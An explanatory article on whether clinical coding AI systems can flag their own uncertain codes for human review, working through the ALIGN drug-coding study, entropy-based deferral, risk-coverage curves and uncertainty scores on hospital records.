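# Sending uncertain cases to human coders: can we measure whether a clinical coding AI knows when it is wrong?

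## Clinical coding and the case for human review of uncertain codes

Clinical coding means translating written diagnoses, procedures or drugs into codes from a standard list. When a doctor writes that a patient used to smoke, a hospital coder enters Z87.891. Insurers, governments and researchers rely on the codes because free text is hard to count and even harder to use for billing.

AI systems can now do part of the work of clinical coding, though they make many errors. Developers often add a safeguard called deferral, in which a person reviews the codes that the model assigns low confidence and the rest go through unchecked. Deferral helps only if the model tends to assign lower confidence to the codes it gets wrong, which researchers can measure.

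### A short record, coded by hand

*CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026), a paper on automated coding, includes a fragment of a discharge summary with five of its codes. The patient arrived from another hospital's emergency department with cirrhosis and a long list of other conditions, most of them abbreviated. The codes come from ICD-9, an edition of the International Classification of Diseases that US hospitals stopped using in 2015. The last column of the table adds the nearest code in its US successor, ICD-10-CM.

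| Words in the record | ICD-9 code | What the code means | Nearest ICD-10-CM code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 309.81 | Post-traumatic stress disorder | F43.10 |
| HCV cirrhosis | 070.70 | Unspecified viral hepatitis C without hepatic coma | B19.20 |
| Bipolar affective disorder, currently manic, mild | 296.80 | Bipolar disorder, unspecified | F31.9 |
| COPD | 496 | Chronic airway obstruction, not elsewhere classified | J44.9 |
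| Past history of smoking | V15.82 | Personal history of tobacco use | Z87.891 |

Coding even this fragment takes judgement. The note describes a current, mild manic episode, which has its own ICD-9 code (296.41), but the record has the less specific 296.80. The coder also has to know what to leave out. The patient has no history of abnormal Pap smears, and that needs no code. The HIV infection and the fluid in the abdomen do need codes, which the illustration does not show.

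Trained coders start with an alphabetical index of clinical terms, as Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code Like Humans*. The entry for "sepsis", for example, lists A22.7 for sepsis caused by anthrax and T81.44 for sepsis after a procedure. The coder then checks the full code list for anything more specific and consults the official guidelines, which are 115 pages long in the US. A professional takes about half an hour to code an inpatient case.

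### The coding systems and the people who use them

ICD is the most widely used system for coding diagnoses. Its codes form a tree. In A22.7, the letter gives the chapter, the 22 gives the category (anthrax), and the digit after the point gives the form of the disease. ICD-10-CM has over 70,000 codes, compared with about 9,000 in the previous edition. The UK's National Health Service uses a coarser version of ICD-10, so a score on one version is weak evidence of performance on the other.

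Drugs have their own list, the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), with several thousand codes at its lowest level. It sorts drugs first by the part of the body they act on and then, over four more levels, by use and chemistry. The diabetes drug metformin is A10BA02. Some drugs have more than one code. Aspirin is B01AC06 when taken to prevent clots and N02BA01 when taken for pain, so a coder can't choose the right code from the drug's name alone.

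Drug companies and regulators record side effects and medical histories in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Its lowest level has more than 80,000 terms, many of them close to the words that patients and investigators use. For example, "feeling queasy" falls under the preferred term "nausea". Two intermediate levels then connect "nausea" to gastrointestinal disorders, one of 27 broad classes. Clinicians use SNOMED CT, which has more than 350,000 concepts, to describe findings in detail in electronic records. Its concepts can have several parents, so viral pneumonia is classified under both infections and lung diseases.

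People who will never see the original note rely on the codes from each list. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) explains that in US hospitals, the ICD codes for a stay determine its Diagnosis Related Group, and each group has a set payment rate. Trial analysts count side effects by MedDRA term, so two spellings of the same complaint must end up under the same term. Health statisticians use the codes in hospital records to estimate how common a disease is. A wrong code can therefore lead to a wrong payment, a miscounted side effect or an inaccurate estimate of how common a disease is.

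### One right code, or many

A trial database entry such as "metformin 500 mg" needs one ATC code, so the model's answer is either right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of right answers. ALIGN, the trial-coding system in the next section, works on tasks of this kind. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) covers a similar task, matching written psychiatric diagnoses to ICD codes.

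A hospital record usually needs several codes. In MIMIC-IV, a large public database of records from one US medical center, Gan and colleagues found that only about 1% of stays had a single three-digit ICD-10-CM category, and more than half had at least six.

One wrong code can force a coder to reread the entire note, so for deferral it is often useful to know whether the whole set of codes is right. If a model gets each code right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-code record fully right only about 60% of the time. A code the model omits has no score, unless the system scores every code in the classification, and a reviewer who sees only the doubtful codes has no prompt to look for it. Good results on single-code tasks therefore cannot be assumed to hold for hospital records without further testing.

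### How accurate AI coding is in 2026

Most papers on whole records report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's codes that are right, and recall is the share of the right codes that the model finds. If a record has five right codes and the model lists six codes, four of them right, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5 and F1 is about 0.73. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes affect it most. Macro-F1 averages over the codes, so a code that appears twice counts as much as one that appears ten thousand times.

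A coding model's scores depend heavily on the code list. In August 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested their CoLa-ICD model on ICD-9 records. It had a micro-F1 of 0.741 and a macro-F1 of 0.698 on the 50 most frequent codes, but only 0.621 and 0.135 on the full list of 8,929 codes. On ICD-10 records, with 26,096 codes, the two figures were 0.600 and 0.108.

Researchers still often use short lists of codes, though these don't reflect the work of any real hospital. The 50 most frequent codes account for about a third of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, the older version of the database, but Gan and colleagues found no stay there that those codes covered completely. Even the top 800 codes fully covered only about a fifth of stays.

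The drop comes partly from rare codes, for which a model has few training examples, and partly from the length of the code list. Corti's *Symphony for Medical Coding*, the company's undated evaluation of its own product, gives diabetes as an example. The full list has many neighbouring diabetes codes, and a test that includes only one or two of them cannot detect whether a model confuses the rest. In 2025, Motzfeldt and colleagues measured something close to this effect of list length with an agent system built on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its micro-F1 was 0.38 with about 1,000 codes to choose from and 0.32 with all 70,000.

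The large commercial language models fail in different places from the older classifiers. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, compared several systems in September 2026 on 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries:

| System | Micro-F1, rare codes | Micro-F1, common codes |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on MIMIC-IV | 0.227 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker, a fixed sequence of coding steps | 0.560 | 0.607 |
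| Claude Opus 4.6 with free use of coding reference tools | 0.354 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.2 with free use of coding reference tools | 0.329 | 0.538 |

CodeSeeker looks best overall here, but it scored below 0.03 on a second set of notes, which were about injuries. Injury codes need companion codes for how and where the injury happened, and CodeSeeker's fixed steps hardly ever retrieved them. Omissions like these are the errors that a score attached to each proposed code is least likely to expose.

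Other 2026 results vary with the test. In *LearnActCoder*, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) used one GPT-5 agent to propose codes and another to judge them. In September they reported an average F1 per note of 40.8% for ICD-10 on 250 MIMIC-IV notes, and 15.4% for US procedure and service codes. Corti reports an F1 of 32.9% for its own system and 18.1% for GPT-5.4 on UK neurology notes, using the full UK code list. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reported the highest of these full-code scores in March. Its fine-tuned Llama 3-70B reached 70.4% on exact ICD-10-CM codes, up from 18.0% before tuning. Both the training and test notes were synthetic, so the score probably overstates how well the model would do on real notes. The model's F1 for the broad category was 86.4%, which suggests that many of its errors were in the detail of the code.

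General-purpose models released since these tests may well do better. But on real notes and long code lists, none of the systems tested came close to being accurate enough for a hospital to accept every code without review.

### How deferral works

Yock and colleagues state that a human expert must review all of their systems' codes before any deployment, and Motzfeldt and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing approach was ready to replace human coders. But reviewing every code takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. A coder in Scotland handles about 60 cases a day, according to figures that Corti cites, and backlogs can delay coding by months. Gan and colleagues suggest automating only the cases a machine can handle, and they say the main difficulty is choosing those cases. One way to choose them is to have the system defer uncertain cases to human coders.

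In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Developers run the model on records that people have already coded. In such a test, the code that counts as correct is the reference code.
2. For each case the model produces a code and an uncertainty score, meaning any number that orders cases from least to most doubtful. Often this is a confidence score, which says how likely the code is to be right.
3. The developers choose a threshold from the test results, trading errors against reviewers' time.
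4. In use, the software accepts each new code whose confidence reaches the threshold. These are the automated codes. All other cases go to a reviewer.
5. The reviewer reads the original text and confirms the model's code or replaces it.

Two numbers describe the result, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines both for multiple-choice questions. Carried over to coding, they are:

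coverage = automated codes ÷ all codes

residual error = wrong automated codes ÷ automated codes

The deferral rate is the share of cases sent to human reviewers, or one minus coverage. Suppose a model codes 1,000 drug names, 100 of them wrongly, and a threshold defers 200 for review. If those 200 were chosen at random, they would include about 20 of the wrong codes. Reviewers would fix those 20, but the 800 automated codes would still contain about 80 errors, the same 10% error rate as without review. If the uncertainty score instead places 70 of the wrong codes among the 200, only 30 remain in the automated codes, and residual error falls to 3.75% for the same amount of reviewing.

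Medical researchers increasingly present deferral as a safety measure. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a study in eye medicine, calls it a promising way to ensure clinical safety. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, want it built into AI systems that draft treatment guidelines. They warn that a system that defers too often withholds sound advice and wastes the time it was meant to save, and they present their proposals as untested. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) openly oppose relying on human review at all. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, they argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe.

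### Five premises

Five separate things have to be true for the safeguard to work in coding, and none of them can make up for weakness in another.

1. The uncertainty score ranks wrong codes first. A wrong code that comes with high confidence passes straight through, and no reviewer ever sees it.

2. The hospital or trial sponsor can state the error left among the automated codes. Good ranking does not supply this figure. A score could put every wrong code ahead of every right one and still give no hint whether the automated codes contain 1% errors or 10%.

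3. The reference codes are right. Ghaffari and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth" for the billing codes in MIMIC, because billing records can include conditions that the discharge summary never mentions. If the reference is wrong, the test can count a sound code as an error, or an error as sound.

4. The test result holds for new records. Much of the evidence on coding comes from MIMIC, which means one medical center, and the code lists themselves change every year.

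5. The reviewer corrects what the model defers. Research on other clinical tasks gives reason for doubt. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image and text models, cites a 2025 study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model at all.

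## What one study meant by a system that "knows what it doesn't know"

In *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024), Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues at AstraZeneca and the University of Cambridge tested deferral on drug names from old clinical trials. Their system, ALIGN, has a large language model choose a code from a short list, then measures how widely the model spreads its confidence over the options. They write that this measure ensures the system "knows what it doesn't know".

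Their evidence comes from a simulation in which ALIGN deferred the 30% of drugs whose codes were most uncertain, and the researchers filled in the reference codes for those drugs. Overall accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to about 90%. Deferring the same number of drugs at random helped much less. The 90% includes the codes the researchers filled in, so it does not measure ALIGN's accuracy alone.

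### Drug names from 22 old trials

Drug companies want to reuse data from patients who received a placebo or standard care in earlier trials, so that new trials can recruit fewer people. They first have to convert the old trials' records to the same codes, and many of those records have no codes at all. Seedat and colleagues say matching up a few dozen trials by hand takes three to six months.

The study used data from 22 trials, 10 in rheumatoid arthritis and 12 in lupus, from TransCelerate BioPharma, an organisation through which drug companies share trial data. ALIGN had to assign ATC codes to the drugs patients were taking and MedDRA codes to their medical histories. The deferral test covered only the drugs.

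Human coders had already coded these drugs to the fourth ATC level, which gives the chemical group but not the individual drug. For metformin, whose full code is A10BA02, the level 4 code is A10BA. The researchers counted each combination of drug name and route (by mouth, by injection and so on) once, however many patients had it. The route matters because a drug such as acetylcysteine has different codes for different uses. Coders sometimes disagreed, and gave the contraceptive Anovlar three different codes within a single study. When a combination had several codes, the researchers used the most common one as the reference code.

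ALIGN learned nothing from these records beforehand, so the developers could use all of the data for testing. They wanted a system that a company could apply to new trials without first coding examples by hand.

### From a drug name to a multiple-choice question

ALIGN first collects candidate codes. One search finds ten code descriptions that share words with the drug entry, and another finds ten with a similar meaning. The language model also briefly describes the drug, lists its other names and proposes codes of its own. These proposals supplied 83% of the right answers for arthritis and 81% for lupus, and the search by meaning supplied most of the rest.

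A second step filters the candidates. ALIGN fetches each code's official description, asks a language model whether it supports the match with the drug, and drops the code if the answer is no. This check removed about a third of the candidates suggested by the model and by the search by meaning, and about half of those found by the keyword search. Seedat and colleagues do not report how many of the dropped codes were right.

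The remaining codes become the options in a multiple-choice question. For aspirin, option A might be B01AC (for preventing clots), option B might be N02BA (for pain), and the last option is always "None". The model writes its reasoning, then answers with a single letter. The software blocks every other answer by adding a large bonus to the scores of the permitted letters. It then takes the probability the model gave each letter and rescales these to add up to 1.

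*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reviews research finding that models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right, so asking the model how sure it was would probably have told the developers little. An alternative is to use token probabilities, the numbers a model computes as it picks each piece of text. These are hard to use on a long answer because many of its tokens have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. A one-letter answer avoids this problem.

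Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, provide some support for this design from outside medicine. They had a small open model answer reading-comprehension questions and measured how well different scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored 0.80 when averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote. The model's stated confidence did little better than chance.

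A possible weakness of ALIGN's version is that the model picks its letter after writing out its reasoning. If the reasoning ends by recommending option B, the model will probably put most of its confidence on B even if the reasoning was poor. Seedat and colleagues do not report what happens to the scores without the reasoning step.

### Entropy as a measure of doubt

ALIGN combines the letter probabilities into one uncertainty score, called predictive entropy:

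H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and the sum runs over every option, including "None". Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one option and highest when it gives every option the same probability. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. Another base would multiply every score by the same factor, so their order would stay the same.

The probabilities in this example are invented:

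| Drug entry | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | A10BA 0.97, A10BD 0.02, None 0.01 | 0.22 bits |
| Aspirin, with no reason for use | B01AC 0.50, N02BA 0.45, None 0.05 | 1.23 bits |

Three options can give at most 1.58 bits, so the aspirin entry is close to the maximum. If the threshold were 1 bit, the software would accept the metformin code and send aspirin to a reviewer, who could check why the patient was taking it.

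Entropy can differ between two cases even when the model's first choice is equally likely to be wrong in both. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.5 in each case. In the first case, a single alternative has the other 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. In the second, five alternatives have 0.1 each, and the entropy is 2.16 bits. If the probabilities are accurate, the first choice is equally likely to be right in both cases, but ALIGN would defer the second one sooner. A simpler score, the probability of the first choice, would be the same for both. Seedat and colleagues compared entropy only with random deferral, so their results don't show which score is better.

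### What deferring 30% of the codes achieved

The main results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024. Before any cases were deferred, ALIGN was clearly more accurate than the simpler methods. The table gives the percentage of level 4 codes each method got right, with arthritis first and lupus second. "Common" drugs are those that together make up 80% of drug entries in the trials.

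| Method | All drugs | Common drugs | Uncommon drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 50 / 49 | 67 / 65 | 48 / 48 |
| Searching for codes, then asking the model to pick | 65 / 66 | 85 / 77 | 63 / 66 |
| ALIGN | 72 / 73 | 89 / 86 | 70 / 73 |

These figures are best read as approximate. ATC levels are nested, so a code that is right at level 3 must also be right at level 2. Yet for common arthritis drugs, ALIGN's accuracy is higher at level 3 (94.5%) than at level 2 (93.2%). The researchers may have scored the levels on different cases or in different runs.

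Seedat and colleagues then simulated human review. They deferred the codes with the highest entropy, assumed that reviewers would always supply the reference code, and calculated accuracy across all the codes, including the deferred ones. With about 30% deferred, accuracy was "approaching 90%".

By a rough calculation, about 86% of the codes that nobody checked were right. At 72% accuracy, 28 of every 100 codes are wrong. If accuracy after review is 90%, 10 errors remain, so the 30 deferred codes must have included 18 errors and 12 codes that were already right. The 10 remaining errors are among the 70 automated codes, which leaves 60 of those right.

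Two useful comparisons for this result are random deferral, which picks the 30 codes by chance and so catches about 30% of the errors, and perfect deferral, which picks the wrong codes first.

| How the 30 codes are chosen | Errors caught, of 28 | Accuracy of all 100 codes after review | Accuracy of the 70 automated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | About 8 | 80% | 72% |
| ALIGN's entropy | 18 | 90% | 86% |
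| Perfect deferral | 28 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 18-point rise in this example, about 8 points come from having people code 30 of the drugs. Choosing those drugs by entropy adds the other 10, about half of the most it could have added. ALIGN's uncertainty score therefore carries real information about its errors, but about 14% of the automated codes would still be wrong, down from 28%. These figures assume that "approaching 90%" meant 90%. If it meant 88%, about 17% of the automated codes would be wrong.

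Other researchers report the accuracy of the accepted cases directly. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calls this selective accuracy, and also defines a "risk reduction", the share of the original errors that the system no longer accepts. ALIGN's risk reduction in the example would be 18/28, or 64%, but random deferral would already achieve 30%. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of AI labelling of radiology reports, chose confidence thresholds on one half of the test data, applied them to the other half, and scored accepted and reviewed reports separately. The reviewed reports consistently scored lower, as they should if the confidence scores are useful.

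Meldau, of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, tested Koda, an AI drug-coding engine with built-in deferral, on reports of side effects. Koda coded 89% of the drugs automatically, with an accuracy of 97%. Its task was probably easier than ALIGN's, since an exact match in the dictionary was enough to code 61% of the drugs, so these results don't show that Koda is better at recognising its own errors. But a company can see from the two figures how much work Koda leaves for people and roughly how many errors to expect among the drugs it codes automatically, whereas for ALIGN it has to do the arithmetic above.

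### When the right code is not on the list

ALIGN can only choose among the codes on its list, and the list often lacks the right one. The prediction set lacked the reference code in about 21% of cases for arthritis drugs and 22% for lupus drugs.

Missing codes therefore account for most of ALIGN's errors. For about 21 of the 28 wrong codes in the example, the right code was not available to choose. For the other 7 or so, the right code was available but the model chose a different one.

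This matters for deferral because entropy measures only how the model divides its confidence among the listed options. Suppose the right code for a drug is missing from the list, and the model puts 0.97 on a wrong code, 0.02 on another and 0.01 on "None". The entropy is 0.22 bits, the same as for metformin in the earlier example, so the software would accept the wrong code.

Even so, the cases deferred for high entropy must include at least 11 of the 21 where the right code was missing from the list. They contained about 18 errors, and the right code was on the list for at most 7 of those. A plausible explanation is that the model is often uncertain when none of the options fits well.

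The "None" option should help here, but only if the model uses it and the software handles it properly. If the model is 97% sure the answer is "None", entropy is again very low, so a rule based on entropy alone would not defer the case. A sensible system would send every "None" to a reviewer regardless of entropy. Seedat and colleagues don't say whether ALIGN does this.

Models may also choose "None" too rarely. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on choosing codes for primary care and found that they seldom selected "no code", which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. Some entries in the ALIGN data, such as Epikajutsuto, a traditional Japanese medicine, have no suitable code, so any code the model picks for them is wrong.

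### Uncommon drugs

Seedat and colleagues emphasise that deferral helped most with uncommon drugs, where accuracy rose by more than 15 points. This is the best argument for their approach. Common drugs are easy to code, and a company could check the most frequent ones by hand once, but there are too many uncommon drugs for that. ALIGN gets 27–30% of the uncommon ones wrong, so finding the doubtful cases saves a lot of work.

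Deferral raises accuracy more for uncommon drugs because ALIGN makes more errors on them, so the larger gain is not evidence that entropy works better there. For arthritis, deferring a random 30% of cases would raise accuracy by about 9 points for uncommon drugs and about 3 points for common ones. ALIGN already gets 89% of the common drugs right, so even perfect deferral could add only 11 points.

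Models may also be overconfident about unfamiliar drug names. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested three models, including Gemini 3, on drugs that don't exist. When the models treated a made-up drug as real, 66–98% of their answers expressed no doubt about it. The study looked at the wording of the answers, and a model's token probabilities might still reflect doubt. ALIGN's check against official descriptions should also help. But deferral would miss a confident mistake about an obscure drug.

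The test counts each combination of drug and route once, however often it appears, so uncommon drugs get far more weight than they have in the trial records. Common drugs account for 80% of the entries but, judging from the published accuracies, only about 9% of the combinations for arthritis and 4–5% for lupus. If each entry counted separately, ALIGN's accuracy before deferral would be roughly 85% for arthritis and 83% for lupus, assuming that accuracy doesn't vary with frequency among the common drugs or among the uncommon ones.

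Counting each combination once makes sense for planning reviewers' work, because a reviewer can settle the code for a drug and the software can apply it to every patient who took that drug. But this count can mislead in either direction when used to estimate the errors in the finished data. Most of the remaining errors could be in drugs that appear once or twice. However, the most frequent ATC code in the lupus data occurs 10,474 times, and one confident mistake about a drug that common would put thousands of wrong codes into the records.

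### What the medical-history results add

ALIGN also coded medical histories into three levels of MedDRA. This task was easier because coders had already standardised the terms. ALIGN had to place a term like "nausea" in the right group, but didn't have to work out that "feeling queasy" means nausea. At the most specific level tested, the high level term (HLT), ALIGN was right 87% of the time for arthritis and 90% for lupus. The abstract gives these figures for the broader high level group term (HLGT), but the results table gives about 95% for that level.

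A simpler system that searched for codes and then asked the model to pick one did about as well. With the larger GPT-4o, the best version of this simpler system was 3–4 points more accurate than ALIGN at the most specific level. Seedat and colleagues still recommend ALIGN for medical histories because it can flag uncertain cases for review. But they report no deferral results for MedDRA, so their paper doesn't show that ALIGN's uncertainty score finds the errors there.

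### What a company would still need to know

A company using ALIGN on new trials would have to decide how many codes to defer. The simulation only partly helps, because it shows the accuracy for different amounts of deferral on trials whose correct codes the researchers already knew. On new trials, the company would not know how many of the automated codes were wrong.

If ALIGN's confidence scores were well calibrated, codes with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time, and the scores could be used to estimate how often its codes are wrong. Seedat and colleagues cite earlier research in which token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but they report no calibration error for ALIGN itself. They also describe an extension called conformal prediction, which would use a sample of coded records to produce lists that contain the right code with a chosen probability,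 but they give no results for it.

The 100-code example also assumes that reviewers always supply the reference code, which is optimistic because human coders in one study gave Anovlar three codes. If reviewers got 10% of the 30 deferred codes wrong, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 87%.

### Would newer models do better?

ALIGN's results belong to the period of GPT-4o, and its advantage was already shrinking within that generation. With GPT-4o-mini, ALIGN was 21–23 points more accurate on drug codes than the same model simply asked to reason step by step. With GPT-4o, the gap was only 4–5 points:

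| Method | Arthritis drugs | Lupus drugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 51% | 50% |
| ALIGN with GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 73% | 76% |
| ALIGN with GPT-4o | 78% | 81% |

Entropy still beat random deferral with GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so reviewers have less to correct, but the remaining errors could well be harder to find if the model makes them with more confidence.

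ALIGN also needs token probabilities, and Alves and Vermeersch point out that a model that companies reach over the internet may not return them. One way around this is to ask the model the same question many times. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, a study of police reports, had each model label every report ten times and calculated entropy from how often the labels differed. ALIGN with GPT-4o-mini cost $0.0007 per code, so ten runs would still cost less than a cent per code.

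A similar, more recent test comes from cancer research. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to divide the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma into "lines" of therapy, deciding at each change of treatment whether a new line had begun. Although this is not clinical coding, the test is similar in that clinicians had already made the same decisions, and the researchers simulated what would happen if clinicians reviewed only some of the patients.

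The researchers compared four ways of choosing which patients to review. Two were random deferral and perfect deferral. The third started with the patients for whom the model stated the lowest confidence. The fourth, their own method, was based on how often clinicians had overturned the model on similar treatment changes, and it started with the patients whose decisions had the least support.

| Who is reviewed first | Unreviewed patients with no errors, after 28% reviewed | Share reviewed before errors fell to 5% of all patients |
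|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 70% | 82% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 78% | 62% |
| Least support from clinicians' earlier decisions | 85% | 45% |
| Patients with errors (perfect deferral) | 94% | 30% |

The model started with errors in about 30% of patients, close to ALIGN's starting point. After a similar amount of review, ALIGN's automated codes were about 86% right, near the result for the researchers' own method and well above the result for stated confidence. The tasks are too different to conclude that token probabilities were the reason. Oni and colleagues also gave the model each batch of reviewed cases as examples for the next round, which ALIGN's simulation did not do.

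The study's results do show why relying on a newer model's stated confidence can be a mistake. GPT-5-mini rated its confidence at 8 or higher out of 10 for 96% of its decisions. Because the ratings varied so little, the overall confidence score for a patient depended mostly on the number of treatment changes, and reviewers started with the patients who had the longest histories.

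## Whether uncertainty scores pick out the wrong codes

*OmniMed-Jev* opens with two imaginary models that make the same diagnoses. One stays highly confident on the cases it gets wrong, and the other becomes less confident. Both have the same accuracy, but only the second model's confidence would help a hospital choose which cases to check.

The two models differ in error ranking, which is how well an uncertainty score places wrong codes ahead of right ones in the review queue. Error ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be good even when the scores are far too high or too low. For example, halving every score would still send the same codes to reviewers in the same order.

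The ALIGN calculation in the previous section used a single deferral rate, 30%. A score can do well at one rate and badly at another, so researchers often plot its performance across all rates.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten codes

Suppose a model codes ten drug names and gets three wrong. The table, which uses invented numbers, lists the codes from most to least confident. The software accepts codes from the top and defers the rest. Each row gives the residual error if that code is the last one accepted.

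| Confidence | Right or wrong | Coverage | Residual error | Residual error with perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.71 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.62 | Right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
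| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

If three of ten codes are wrong, and the software defers three codes but accepts one of the wrong ones, the residual error is one in seven, or 14%. Perfect deferral would have sent all three wrong codes to the reviewer and left no errors. Random deferral would leave an average residual error of 30% at every coverage.

The risk-coverage curve plots residual error against coverage. It can fall as well as rise. Between 50% and 70% coverage, the software accepts two more codes, both correct, so the one error it has already accepted becomes a smaller share of the total. With only ten codes, a single error moves the curve a long way, and a developer who picked a threshold at one of the dips could easily see a higher error rate on the next ten.

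### Turning the curve into one number

Researchers compare scores by the area under this curve. Here the area is roughly the average of the ten residual errors, 0.128. Random deferral has an area of 0.300 and perfect deferral 0.065. The area for perfect deferral isn't zero because all three errors are included once the software accepts everything.

The raw area depends heavily on how accurate the model is to begin with, so researchers normalise it:

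normalised area = (random area − score's area) ÷ (random area − perfect area)

In the example, this is (0.300 − 0.128) ÷ (0.300 − 0.065), or 0.73. Random deferral always gets 0 and perfect deferral gets 1. A negative number means the hospital would have done better to choose cases at random.

The normalised area is very sensitive to confident errors. If the wrong code with a confidence of 0.91 had been the most confident of the ten, and the other nine had kept their order, the normalised area would have fallen from 0.73 to −0.16. An error at the top of the list counts at every coverage, and it makes up at least half of the accepted codes when the software accepts only one or two.

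Few hospitals would want a system that defers 90% of its codes, so it can make sense to measure only the part of the curve where the system defers half or less. On that part, both versions of the list score 0.45, because each has one wrong code among its first five. Readers therefore need to know which part of the curve a study's figure covers to interpret it.

The result also depends on the measure used. Alves and Vermeersch measure the probability that a randomly chosen wrong code is scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The original list gets 0.81 on this measure. The list with the confident error gets 0.62, which is better than chance, though its normalised area is worse than chance.

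Neither measure gives the error rate among the codes the software accepts. In the ten-code example, the normalised area is 0.73, but when the software accepts seven codes, 14% of them are wrong.

### Where uncertainty scores come from

The score that takes the least computation is the top probability, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. ALIGN's entropy score is closely related. Systems for hospital records usually make a separate yes-or-no decision about each code, so their most uncertain decisions are those with a probability near 0.5.

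A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The record may lack the information needed to choose a code, as when it lists aspirin but not why the patient takes it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training wouldn't reduce it. The model may also have been trained on too few similar records, as with a rare disease. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it. The probability a model gives its top code mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, so a model can give a wrong code a very high probability on an unfamiliar record.

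One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to run slightly different versions of it on the same record and check whether their outputs agree. Dropout is an easy way to create these versions. During training, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same record many times, each run uses a slightly different network.

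A common measure of disagreement uses the entropy H from the previous section:

disagreement = H(average probability over the runs) − average of H over the runs

Two runs are enough to show how it works:

| Probability that the code applies, in each run | Average probability | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
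| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The average probability is 0.50 in both cases, so a score based only on the average would be the same for both. In the first case, both versions of the model assign a probability near 0.50, which points to an ambiguous record, or data doubt. In the second, one version assigns a high probability and the other a low one, which points to model doubt.

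Another approach is to measure how far a record lies from the training data. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, h, before it chooses a code. Developers can compare h with μ, the average list for training records with the same code:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance divides by Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary among the training records and how they vary together. A difference therefore counts for more where the training records hardly differ from each other. The distance should flag a drug name unlike anything in the training data, but it would probably miss an ambiguous aspirin entry, because the training data contains thousands of them.

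Hybrid scores are meant to catch both problems. A simple hybrid would rank cases by top probability, rank them again by distance, and defer those with the highest weighted sum of the two ranks. Developers would have to choose the weights using records whose correct codes they already knew.

### How the scores did on hospital records

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) compared these families of scores on several medical tasks, including prediction of the 50 most frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. The table gives the normalised areas, where 0 is random deferral and 1 is perfect deferral.

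| Uncertainty score | First half of the curve | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Top probability | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dropout methods | −0.04 to −0.23 | −0.21 to −0.26 |

Even the best hybrid achieved only about a third of the improvement that perfect deferral would have brought. Top probability, which requires no extra computation, achieved a quarter. Both help identify the model's errors, but a hospital that relied on either would still accept many errors that a better ranking would have sent for review.

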